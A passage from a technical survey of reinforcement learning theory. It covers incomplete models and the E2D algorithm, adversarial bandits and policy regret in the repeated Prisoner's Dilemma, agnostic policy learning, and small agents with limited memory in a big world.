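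Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced coefficients of this kind for ordinary models in 2021. In one of their versions, models beyond the distance limit don't count. Appel and Kosoy could not extend the algorithm for that version to incomplete models, because it gave no guarantee against models beyond the limit. In the fuzzy version, a model at twice the permitted squared distance can have a weight of 1/2, so it still constrains the agent.

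### From forecasts to decisions

The E2D ("Estimations to Decisions") algorithm uses this coefficient. In each round, an estimator turns the history into a forecast. The agent then computes the coefficient over the models it has not yet discarded and draws its action from the distribution p that attains the minimum. After the observation, it discards any model whose total squared distance from the forecasts so far is too large.

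Two quantities measure the quality of the estimator. With probability at least 1 − δ, the forecasts' total squared distance from any true model is at most β. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total amount by which they overstate the agent's expected reward is at most α. For ε = √(β/T), Appel and Kosoy prove that against every model in the class, E2D's regret is at most

2T·dec_ε(𝓗) + α + 2Tδ.

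If the coefficient is proportional to ε, the first term grows like √(βT).

The forecasts come from a *robust universal estimator*, which works like the betting market in Kosoy's 2017 theorem, with one bettor for each model. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

Unlike the 2017 theorem, this one gives a rate. For a finite class of |𝓗| models, β is at most ln(2|𝓗|/δ), however many rounds there are. With 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, this is about 12.2. We can apply this bound to the copied bits by treating each pair as one observation. A forecast that gives the two bits a 90% chance of matching has a squared distance of 0.051 from the copying rule. So with probability 99%, the estimator gives a match a probability of 0.9 or less on fewer than 240 pairs, even out of millions. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy cover the class with finitely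 many slightly enlarged models and run the same market on those.

### Why the market needs a pessimist

A forecast can be consistent with a true model and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a true model guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm really gives 0.8, and the estimator keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast never contradicts the model, so the model's bettor has no reason to bet against it. But if another true model guarantees 0.85 from a second arm, an agent that trusts the forecast stays with the first arm and gets 0.05 less per round than the second arm guarantees. Kosoy's early proposal to maximise expected reward under a market's forecasts had the same weakness. Complete models don't have this problem, because a forecast close to the one true distribution also gets the reward about right.

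Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecast. In each round, its wealth is multiplied by

1 + s·(forecast reward − actual reward), with s = √(ln 2 / T) for T ≥ 3.

Over 10,000 rounds, s is about 0.008. If the forecast stayed at 0.9 while the arm yielded 0.8, the pessimist's wealth would typically grow almost 4,000-fold. But the pessimist starts with nearly half of the market's wealth, so its wealth can only about double, and the forecast therefore has to fall.

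The resulting bound on α is √T·(2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 470, or 0.047 per round. Forecasts can still be too high in some rounds, but their average excess shrinks like 1/√T. The pessimist does not correct forecasts that are too low, because an agent loses nothing by relying on them if it earns more than it expected.

### Which classes are learnable

Appel and Kosoy call a class *learnable* if some algorithm keeps its regret against every model in it below a constant times T^q for some q < 1. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and α and β grow more slowly than T by some power, E2D achieves this. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm does. Together, the two results characterise learnability in this sense, but they don't determine the best exponent:

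| Coefficient proportional to | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | The theorem does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

These rates leave out the factor that comes from estimation. For Kosoy's linear bandits, the new method reduces this factor from D_Z² to D_Z, and Kosoy had already shown that a factor of D_Z is unavoidable. When the dimension D_Z is 20, the new bound is 20 times lower, up to constants and logarithms.

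### Learning a robust Markov decision process

The same method applies when each round is an episode of many steps. Suppose the environment is an unknown robust Markov decision process with S states and A actions, and it resets after H steps. Appel and Kosoy treat the policy for a whole episode as one action and everything that happens during the episode as one observation. They prove that an agent can achieve regret of order

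H√(S³AT)

over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires that, for some behaviour the model permits, the expected reward from any step to the end of the episode is at most 1, whatever policy the agent follows.

The class of all such processes is infinite-dimensional, so the agent cannot learn it by covering it with finitely many models. Appel and Kosoy replace each process with a less detailed model. For every step and state, this model has one recommended action and a lower bound on the expected sum of the immediate reward and a number attached to the next state. It does not constrain the effects of other actions. Every process has a replacement that is true whenever the process is, and low regret against the replacement implies low regret against the original. The agent therefore only has to learn what a good policy guarantees. With finitely many states and actions, these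 inequalities do not cause the trouble they caused for IUCB.

The earlier rate came from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*. They studied an agent that cannot see its opponents' actions and proved a bound of order T^(2/3) against the minimax value of the game, regardless of how many actions the opponents have. In Appel and Kosoy's notation, their bound is H²(SAT²)^(1/3). It allows total rewards of up to H per episode, so we have to divide it by H to compare the two. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower when

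H√(S³AT) < H(SAT²)^(1/3), which means T > S⁷A.

For 10 states and 4 actions, this requires more than 40 million episodes. At that point, both bounds allow an average regret of 0.01H per episode, which is a tenth of the available reward if H is 10. For shorter tasks, the older bound is stronger.

The new bound is not an improvement in every game that Tian and colleagues consider. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that Appel and Kosoy compare the agent with the value of a game in which the opponent moves second. Suppose the agent earns a point by guessing whether its opponent chooses heads or tails. If they choose at the same time, the agent can guarantee an expected half point by tossing a coin. If the opponent can choose after seeing the guess, the agent can guarantee nothing, so by this standard an agent that never earns a point has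 no regret. Appel and Kosoy's bound holds even against an opponent that reacts to each action, but it guarantees little when the opponent cannot.

### The search for a faster and practical algorithm

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret of order √T. They cite one that does so when the agent can see its opponent's actions, but they consider that assumption unnatural for an agent learning about the real world.

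The first of two papers by Liu and colleagues made progress on opponents that rarely change their policy. It compares the agent's reward with the value of a game in which the opponent can use, in each state, only the policies it used during the T episodes. Against a fixed opponent, this value is the reward of the best response. The paper's algorithm has regret of order √(LT) if the opponent changes its policy L times, and never worse than order T^(2/3). The algorithm does not need L as an input.

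The follow-up paper, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), explains why such algorithms have trouble doing better in the worst case. The algorithms estimate the value of each state from past visits, so their estimates lag behind changes in the opponent's behavior. Suppose a state gives a loss of 0 for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. The running average only reaches 0.01 by the end, so an agent that relies on it underestimates the total loss of 10,000 by almost the full amount. Forgetting old data faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the agent remembers about W episodes out of T, the lag adds about W to its total loss and the noise adds about T/√W. The best compromise is W = T^(2/3), where each adds about T^(2/3).

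Their new algorithm avoids this compromise by keeping a large collection of complete tables of state values. It learns across episodes which tables to trust, and at each state it mixes the corresponding policies. Its regret relative to the same demanding benchmark, with an arbitrary opponent, is of order H^(3/2)S√(AT), where S is now the total number of states across all H steps. If we rescale rewards and count states per step, as Appel and Kosoy do, the two bounds differ only by a factor of √(H/S). The dependence on T and A is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

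However, the algorithm is far too slow to use because it may need as many as (HT + 1)^S tables, or about 10³⁷ with five steps, two states per step and 1,000 episodes. Liu and colleagues leave a polynomial-time version as an open problem. So when opponents can change arbitrarily and their actions are hidden, the practical algorithms still have only the T^(2/3) guarantee.

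## Why not use a learner that assumes nothing about the environment?

E2D's guarantees apply only if at least one of its incomplete models is true, whereas adversarial bandit algorithms need no models. They guarantee that the learner does almost as well as the best single action would have done on the same sequence of rewards, whatever rewards the environment produces.

### How Exp3 learns without a model

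The best-known of these algorithms is Exp3. In each round, the environment gives each of k actions a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes. Exp3 corrects for the missing observations by dividing the loss it sees by the probability p(a) with which it chose the action:

estimated loss of a = observed loss / p(a) if the learner took a, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the learner takes the second of two actions with probability 0.2, and this action's loss is 1. The estimate is 5 when the learner takes the action and 0 when it doesn't, which averages out to the correct value of 1. The learner adds up the estimates from all past rounds to get a total L(a) for each action. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

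exp(−η L(a)),

where η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.01, one estimate of 5 lowers the second action's probability from 0.2 to about 0.192.

*Best-in-hindsight regret* compares the learner with the best fixed action, holding the environment's actual moves as they were. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give Exp3's bound over T rounds as

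√(7Tk ln k).

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 312, or 0.03 per round. It holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm sets the losses in response to the learner's past actions.

A learner that assumes nothing about the environment can do better than one that relies on false models. In market A, the seller with two false demand models earned on average 5 less per round than if it had always charged 4. Exp3 could choose between the same two prices without a demand model. If revenue never exceeds 50 in a round, Exp3's regret after T rounds is at most about 156√T, which is less than the first seller's shortfall of 5T after about 970 rounds. Exp3 would need to store only two running totals, however complicated the buyers were.

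### The Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat

The guarantee is much less attractive when the environment reacts to what the learner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The learner's payoffs are:

| Learner's move | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the learner plays this game repeatedly against *tit-for-tat*, an opponent that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that always cooperates earns 3 per round, while one that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round.

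Best-in-hindsight regret takes the opponent's moves as given. By defecting instead of cooperating, the learner would have earned 2 more in a round where the opponent cooperated and 1 more in a round where the opponent defected. Every round of cooperation therefore adds at least 1 to the learner's regret against always defecting. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner must defect in almost every round. Tit-for-tat then does the same, and the learner's average payoff falls to about 1.

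Over a million rounds, Exp3's bound for payoffs between 0 and 5 is about 15,600, so on average the learner cooperates in less than 1.6% of rounds. Each cooperative move can add at most 3 to what the learner would earn by always defecting, so its average payoff is below 1.05.

By this benchmark, steady cooperation has a regret of 2 per round, because constant defection is credited with 5 points in every round, even though it would earn 5 points only once against tit-for-tat. Arora and colleagues describe the comparison as a peculiar situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's real moves while the learner somehow secretly plays different ones. They also point out that an algorithm can keep its regret low by making the alternatives look bad. If some action always gives every option a loss of 1 in the next round, a learner that keeps taking it soon stops accumulating regret.

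### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose measuring *policy regret* instead, which counts how the environment would have reacted to the alternative. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t as a function of all the actions so far. Policy regret against the best constant action is

max over a of Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − E[Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector has a policy regret of 2T − 4 and a constant cooperator has none. Policy regret and best-in-hindsight regret are the same if the environment ignores past actions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low best-in-hindsight regret. It does not against tit-for-tat, because a learner with low policy regret must average close to 3 per round, which requires cooperating almost all the time and so leads to high best-in-hindsight regret.

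No algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T against every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this using an environment with two actions. In the first round, the learner must take one of them with probability at least 1/2. If the learner takes that action, the environment gives a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it gives a loss of 0. The learner therefore loses at least 1/2 per later round on average, while always taking the other action would have given a loss of 0. Its best-in-hindsight regret is zero, because its actions after the first round don't affect its loss.

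The environment can also exploit a particular algorithm by running a copy of it. If each action's loss equals the probability that Exp3 gives that action, Exp3 drifts towards choosing all actions equally often, and its total loss grows in proportion to T. If it had chosen the same action every time, whichever action that was, its total loss would have grown more slowly. This environment needs little more computation than the learner.

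Guarantees become possible if the environment's memory is bounded, meaning that its response depends only on the current action and the last m actions. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks of length τ. The learner keeps to one action throughout each block, and the algorithm treats the block's average loss as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of a block can still reflect earlier actions. If the original algorithm has regret R(n) over n rounds, the policy regret of the new one is at most

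τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

whenever τ is greater than m. Longer blocks reduce the second term, but they leave fewer observations to learn from. For Exp3, the best compromise gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

Tit-for-tat's move depends only on the learner's previous move. For two actions over a million rounds, the recommended block length is about 47, and with blocks of that length the bound guarantees the learner an average of at least 2.78 per round. With the same weighting rule but no blocks, the learner averaged less than 1.05.

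Arora and colleagues did not know whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. In 2014, Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres proved that it is, up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound holds even when past actions affect the loss only through a penalty for switching from the previous action.

The problem gets harder as the opponent's memory gets longer. If the opponent remembers the last 100 moves, blocks of 47 are too short for the bound to apply. The bound does apply to blocks of 1,600, but it then allows a policy regret of about 0.94 per round over a million rounds. Choosing a good block length for a task of limited length also requires knowing roughly how long the opponent's memory is. So the learner still relies on an assumption about the environment, though a weaker one than a complete model.

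### Strategic experts

A constant action can be a poor benchmark if the best policy reacts to the opponent. Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo's *strategic experts* method compares whole policies, which they call experts. It follows one policy for a stretch of rounds and records the average reward. It then usually chooses the policy with the highest average, but sometimes chooses one at random. Each time the method returns to a policy, it follows that policy for longer.

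The length of the stretches matters even against tit-for-tat. Suppose the learner alternates between stretches of cooperation and stretches of defection. The first round of each stretch is misleading, because the opponent is still responding to the previous one:

| Rounds in each stretch | Average when cooperating | Average when defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
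| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Cooperation looks better only when the stretches last at least four rounds.

Arora and colleagues explain that de Farias and Megiddo have to assume that the learner can find out an action's true value at any point in the game by repeating it for long enough. Tit-for-tat satisfies this condition because it cooperates again after the learner cooperates for one round. The condition fails for an opponent that defects forever after the learner's first defection, because cooperation then earns 0 however long it continues, and the learner can never observe the 3 per round that it would have earned by cooperating from the start.

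In a related result, Ryabko and Hutter showed that environments are learnable in the limit if they allow a learner to recover quickly from its mistakes, but their algorithm is computationally intractable. Arora and colleagues note that bounded memory serves much the same purpose as quick recovery.

### When each trial takes a whole horizon

With a horizon of 1,000 steps, a learner can run only 1,000 fair trials in a million steps, and there may be far too many policies to test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there are 16 deterministic policies that depend only on both players' last moves. If a policy can depend on the last three rounds, there are 64 possible situations and 2⁶⁴ policies, or about 18 billion billion.

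Resetting the environment after every H steps removes permanent traps, but an opponent can still make learning extremely slow. Tian and colleagues proved this for Markov games in which the learner cannot see its opponent's actions. Over K episodes, the worst-case best-in-hindsight regret of any algorithm is at least a constant times

min(√(2ᴴK), K).

The proof uses a kind of combination lock. At each step, the learner is in one of two rooms, labelled 0 and 1, and presses one of two buttons. One room is on the path to a prize, and the opponent chooses its label at random at every step of every episode. In that room, only one button keeps the learner on the path. The room's label and a fixed, secret code of H bits determine which one.

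A policy that follows the code always reaches the end of the path. But because the labels are random, a learner that doesn't know the code can't tell from the rooms it sees whether it is still on the path. Only the reward at the end is informative, and the learner has to get every bit of the code right to reach the better reward. The problem is therefore as hard as a bandit problem with 2ᴴ arms. Regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until there have been on the order of a million episodes for H = 20, or 10¹⁵ for H = 50.

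The lower bound depends on the opponent being able to change where each action leads. Tian and colleagues cite an algorithm for environments in which only the rewards change between episodes. Its regret is of order √(H³S²AK), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Seeing the opponent's actions would not fully solve the problem, because competing with the best policy in hindsight would still be computationally hard, as Tian and colleagues note.

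Appel and Kosoy point out that this lower bound does not apply to maximin regret. An opponent that controls the labels could also treat every room as the wrong one, so no policy can guarantee the prize. Under a model that allows all these moves, a learner that never opens the lock therefore has zero maximin regret. The bound does not apply to the benchmark of Liu and colleagues for a similar reason. Their benchmark uses an imagined opponent that can reuse the real opponent's policies, choosing separately in each state. The real opponent soon uses both labellings in every state, so the imagined opponent can always keep the learner from the prize.

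But with these benchmarks, a learner may miss the prize in every episode even though a fixed policy would have reached it every time. An agent could try to fix this by adding an incomplete model for each possible code. Under each of these models, a policy that uses the right code always reaches the prize, so the agent would have to find the right code among 2ᴴ to have low maximin regret against all of them. The exponential lower bound would apply again.

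### Competing with the best policy in a class

The lock requires an opponent that changes its behaviour between episodes. *Agnostic policy learning* is the study of what a learner can do without a model when the environment follows the same rules in every episode. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) defines the problem as finding a policy in a given class Π whose expected reward is within ε of the best in the class. The class might contain every policy that a certain neural network can represent, but it need not contain an optimal policy for the environment.

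A learner that only has to predict labels can learn without assumptions about the environment, using a number of examples that grows like the logarithm of the number of predictors in its class. Sequential decisions can require far more data. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* gives the example of a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one leaf. The policies are all the fixed sequences of left and right moves, so the logarithm of their number is proportional to H, but the learner may have to try on the order of 2ᴴ leaves.

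In the worst case, the amount of data a learner needs is of order

min(Aᴴ, |Π|, SA) / ε².

Li explains that simple methods nearly match each of the three terms. The learner can try each policy about 1/ε² times, or it can learn the environment state by state. It can also act at random and evaluate each policy using only the episodes in which the random actions matched the policy's choices. This last method multiplies the rewards of those episodes by Aᴴ, for the same reason that Exp3 divides by the probability of an action. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes about 100,000 episodes for H = 10, but about 100 billion for H = 30.

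Some very large policy classes are much easier to learn. Suppose an environment has a million states, and for each state there is a policy that goes right there and left everywhere else. If the environment is deterministic, each of these million policies follows the same path until it reaches the state where it goes right. After 20 steps, all the policies together can reach at most 21 different combinations of state and action.

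*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) calls this number the *spanning capacity* of the class. It is the largest number of state-action combinations that the policies can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. In the worst case, a learner that uses only these policies might have to search that many combinations to find a reward.

If the learner has a simulator that can return to states it has already seen, the spanning capacity determines how much data it needs in the worst case. Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity does not guarantee that learning is tractable. Li describes a class for which the required number of episodes grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity. Learning is tractable if a class has both a small spanning capacity and what Li calls the *sunflower property*. Roughly, this means each policy behaves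 like one of a few core policies unless it passes through a small set of special states. The class in the earlier example has this property, with "always go left" as its only core policy.

### Starting from useful states

A learner can avoid much of the search if it can start some episodes in the middle of the task. In the *exploratory reset* setting, it can start from states drawn from a distribution that covers the important parts of the environment. Older algorithms use these starting states to learn backwards, choosing good actions for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on.

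These algorithms need only a polynomial amount of data if the policy class is *complete*. A class is complete if, for every policy in it and every step, it also contains the improved rule that chooses the best action at that step, given that the policy chooses all later actions. Adding one policy to a complete class can make it incomplete, because the class may not contain the new policy's improved rules.

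Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, asks whether it is enough for the class to contain an optimal policy. The answer depends on what the resets cover. Under the weaker condition, no policy is more than C times as likely to visit a state as the resets are to start there. Under the stronger one, this must hold for the next state after every single action. For fixed C and a fixed number of actions, the amount of data needed in the worst case is:

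| Policy class | Weaker coverage | Stronger coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Polynomial in H | Polynomial in H |
| Contains an optimal policy | Exponential in H | Exponential in √H |
| Any class | Exponential in H | Exponential in H |

The bottom row restates a lower bound from 2025, and the middle row is new. For the weaker condition, Li constructs another combination lock. If the learner starts in the second half of an episode, it sees rewards of 1/2 and 0 equally often whatever it does. If it starts after the first step but still in the first half, it can learn something from the rewards only when it gets every remaining action that matters right. The learner therefore can't work backwards from the end.

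With the stronger coverage, Li's algorithm learns in blocks of √H steps. It tries random actions within each block, which multiplies the data it needs by a factor of A for every step in the block. Errors can also grow by a factor of C at each boundary between blocks. With this block length, both effects are exponential only in √H, but the main factor in the data bound is still about a trillion for H = 100 and A = C = 2. Li gives a short, complete proof of the upper bound but only sketches the proofs of the two lower bounds. In the paper, an August preprint, Li credits GPT 5.6 Pro with helping to obtain the results.

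Better access to the environment can make learning tractable. Li's 2025 thesis gives an algorithm that combines exploratory resets with a simulator. Under the stronger coverage condition, the algorithm needs only a polynomial amount of data in environments where a few hidden states generate a huge variety of observations, even if the policy class doesn't contain an optimal policy.

In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) assume that the policy class is convex and satisfies *variational gradient dominance*. Roughly, this second condition means that a policy is close to the best in the class if no small change within the class would improve it much. The class doesn't have to contain an optimal policy here either. Under these assumptions, they prove bounds on how much data three algorithms need to improve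 a policy step by step. Variational gradient dominance is strictly weaker than the usual completeness and coverage conditions, but whether a class satisfies it depends on the environment, so a learner that assumes nothing about the environment cannot rely on it.

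## What can an agent achieve with a small memory and no model of the whole?

Resets and simulators make learning without a model much easier, but an agent that learns from a single uninterrupted stream of experience has neither. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) describes a research programme on such agents, which are long-lived and interact with a world vastly more complex than they are. Researchers in this tradition ask what an agent can achieve if it keeps a compact summary of its history and never stops learning. They generally do not expect it to represent its environment.

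The motivation comes from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis*. According to a summary by Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. More data cannot fix this. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) similarly says that a small agent cannot store all the information in the world. Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues (2026) add, in their call for a workshop on the subject, that the agent observes only a small portion of the world's state.

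*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalizes the big world hypothesis. Its environments can run any program and have unlimited memory, in which every cell changes by the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, where a square's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite group of cells that reads inputs from its surroundings and writes outputs to them. The number of cells limits the agent's capacity, so a larger agent can produce more patterns of behaviour, but no agent can produce them all.

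### Agent states and optimistic Q-learning

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) prove a guarantee for a very simple agent of this kind. The agent summarises its history in an *agent state* s, which takes one of finitely many values. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates this state by a fixed rule, s′ = f(s, a, o).

The agent also keeps a table with two numbers for each state and action. N(s, a) counts how often it has taken action a in state s. Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and then updates that estimate:

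Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) + β/√N(s, a)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. The first three terms in the brackets compare the new evidence with the old estimate. The last term is a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience with the action. Actions the agent has rarely tried look attractive because of this bonus and because all estimates start at the highest possible value.

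The step size on visit N is α = (1 + 2H)/(N + 2H), where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the horizon. For H = 10, it is 1 on the first visit and 0.175 on the hundredth, when a plain average would use 0.01. The larger steps prevent errors in the estimates from building up exponentially. The agent lengthens its horizon as it learns, roughly in proportion to t^(1/5) after t steps. It plans about 10 steps ahead after 100,000 steps and about 100 steps ahead after 10 billion.

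The speed of learning depends on how long it takes to evaluate a policy. A policy has *averaging time* τ if, after any history, its expected average reward over the next T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average. Let τ be the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the agent state. With S agent states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's regret over T steps is at most

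4ΔT + (√(SA) + τ)T^(4/5) + SA·T^(1/5) + τ⁵,

leaving out constants and logarithms in every term except the first. The number Δ measures what the agent loses by forgetting.

The number of environment states does not appear in the bound because the agent only has to fill in a table with SA entries, however many situations each entry covers. The bound would apply even if the agent were using the World Wide Web through a keyboard and a screen. The complexity of the environment affects the bound only through Δ and τ.

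The constants are so large that, with two states and two actions, the full bound falls below 1 per step only after about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds predict actual performance poorly and value them mainly for identifying the quantities that matter.

### The cost of merging histories

Two histories can lead to the same agent state even though the best achievable value of an action differs between them. The *distortion* Δ of the agent state is the largest such difference, for any horizon of at least τ. The agent's average loss per step eventually falls to 4Δ or less. In some environments, even the best policy that uses only the agent state loses Δ per step, so the guarantee is within a factor of four of the best possible. Some standard planning methods can lose almost τΔ per step. With τ = 100 and Δ = 0.001, that is almost 0.1, compared with at most 0.004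 for the agent.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-state memory is enough against tit-for-tat. If the agent remembers only its own last move, that move determines the opponent's next one, so the distortion is zero. The agent's average regret therefore vanishes, and it eventually earns about 3 per round by cooperating, whereas Exp3 eventually defects.

Now suppose the opponent defects only after three defections in a row. The best policy is to defect twice and then cooperate, which earns (5 + 5 + 3)/3, or about 4.33 per round. The agent should defect again after one defection and cooperate after two, but its memory is the same in both cases. It earns 4 by alternating between the two moves, and at most 4.04 if it occasionally defects again at random instead of cooperating. More data would not close the gap, but the agent could close it with a third memory state for "defected at least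 twice in a row".

The theorem gives no useful guarantee against this opponent. After one defection, the agent can defect and then cooperate for a total of 8, but after three defections the same two moves earn 1. The distortion is therefore about 7 points, so the theorem permits a loss of 28 points per round.

A memory can also be good enough for choosing actions but poor for predicting rewards. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an agent runs a service station with room for one customer, who pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs $0.50. Slow service is free but has a 1/2 chance of finishing at each step. If any of the last dozen customers waited longer than one step, the chance of a new arrival drops from 1 to about 0.1. The agent remembers only whether a customer is present.

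Always serving fast earns the maximum of $0.50 per step, while always serving slowly earns about $0.09. Dong and colleagues compared the Q-learning agent with two others that start with slow service. One estimates the arrival rate and assumes it is fixed. The other occasionally tries fast service to see whether profits rise. Neither ever switches, because a few fast services do not repair the station's reputation. If the agent serves fast 10% of the time, the chance that twelve customers in a row each finish in one step is about 0.08%.

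With hand-tuned schedules for the horizon and the bonus, the Q-learning agent eventually did better than slow service, on average over 200 simulations. It took far longer with the schedules in the theorem. The agent doesn't need to remember the station's reputation, because the best policy is to serve fast whatever the reputation. Its memory therefore leaves reputation out, even though a bad one costs roughly $50 in lost profit before the agent can repair it.

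### Comparisons with agents that share the same memory

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that we should judge a learning agent by how it behaves throughout its life rather than by its final policy. For each history the agent reached, the paper's standard, *hindsight rationality*, measures how much more the agent would have earned over the next H steps by following some fixed policy. The average of these shortfalls should go to zero or below. These fixed policies use the agent's own state representation, so an agent that remembers one move does not have to match one that remembers two. One objection is that a small agent may look good only because its benchmark has the same limitations.

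The standard does count some of the environment's reactions. A constant defector earns 10 in ten rounds against tit-for-tat, but if it switched to cooperation it would earn 0 in the first round and 27 in the next nine, so its regret is 17. If the opponent instead defects forever after a single defection, switching to cooperation no longer helps, so the defector has no regret by this standard. Its policy regret still grows by 2 per round. Bowling and Elelimy reply that their standard measures how well the agent adapts to the situations it actually reaches, and that it needs no information about histories that never happened. They concede that it cannot rank two agents, since different agents reach different situations.

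Dong and colleagues' bound avoids the objection about shared memory because it compares the agent with every policy, including those that use the whole history. The comparison therefore includes the effect of the agent's forgetting, as the term 4Δ in the bound. But the bound requires the best policy that uses the agent state to have a finite averaging time after every history. Steady cooperation against the unforgiving opponent doesn't meet this requirement, because its long-run average depends on whether the agent has ever defected.

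Comparing an agent with every policy can also be too demanding. Suppose the agent's memory for the copied bits has three states: "free bit next", "copy of 0 next" and "copy of 1 next". If the free bits are fair coin tosses, the distortion is zero and the agent's average score approaches 0.75. If they are a fixed sequence that no program can compute, some policy has the whole sequence built in and scores 1 every time. The value of guessing 0 at a free bit then depends on which bit comes next, so the distortion is 1 and the bound is useless. An agent might see no difference between the two cases. Maximin regret for the copying rule is also the same in both, because its benchmark is the score an agent can guarantee.

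### Models that predict only what matters

An agent with a small memory can still use a model if the model leaves out most of the world. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (Talvitie and Singh, 2014) uses the example of Three Card Monte. A dealer shows the player the ace, turns the cards face down and repeatedly swaps two of them. The player then has to say where the ace is.

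A *generative* model gives a probability for every possible next observation, so it has to predict the dealer's swaps, which may require a model of the dealer's mind. The player only needs to predict, for each of the three cards, whether it would be the ace if turned over now. Talvitie and Singh call the list of these predictions a *prediction profile*. Here there are only three possible profiles, and each swap determines which one comes next. If the ace starts in position 2 and the dealer swaps cards 1 and 2 and then cards 2 and 3, the ace ends up in position 1. A model with three states can therefore track the ace perfectly, whatever rule the dealer follows, but it can't predict where the ace will be in ten steps.

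This resembles an incomplete model, since the environments in which the three predictions are always right form a convex set. But a prediction profile model gives exact probabilities for the chosen events, whereas a convex set can also express looser constraints, such as "at least 0.1". Talvitie and Singh's agent also acts directly on the predictions instead of planning for a worst case, so the predictions must be sufficient for good decisions. Talvitie and Singh assume that a designer or another learning process has already chosen such predictions.

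*Value equivalence* uses the agent's task to decide what a model may get wrong. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model that is useful for planning rather than one that is accurate everywhere. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, planning repeatedly computes the *Bellman update*:

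Σ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)v(s′)],

where the first sum is over actions and the second over next states. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if it always gives the same result.

Suppose an action leads to sun, rain or a breakdown with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and v is 10 for sun or rain and 0 for a breakdown. A model with probabilities 0.7, 0 and 0.3 is badly wrong about the weather, but it gives the same expected next value as the true probabilities, 7. If v were 8 for rain, the true expected value would be 6 and the model's would still be 7. Requiring equivalence for more functions and policies rules out more models, and requiring it for all of them leaves only the true one.

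The conditions are linear in the model's rewards and probabilities, so the value-equivalent models also form a convex set when the class of allowed models is convex. An agent with an incomplete model would keep the whole set and make no claim about the weather. A value-equivalent agent picks one model from the set, which may contain false claims about the weather. It relies on those claims not affecting its plans, but they may do so if its task changes. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise stresses that such models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

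An agent that has to handle many tasks can make fewer such omissions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the policy of a sufficiently general agent encodes a model of its environment, and concludes that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model. The proof assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, so it does not settle what an agent in a big world has to learn.

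### Tracking a moving target

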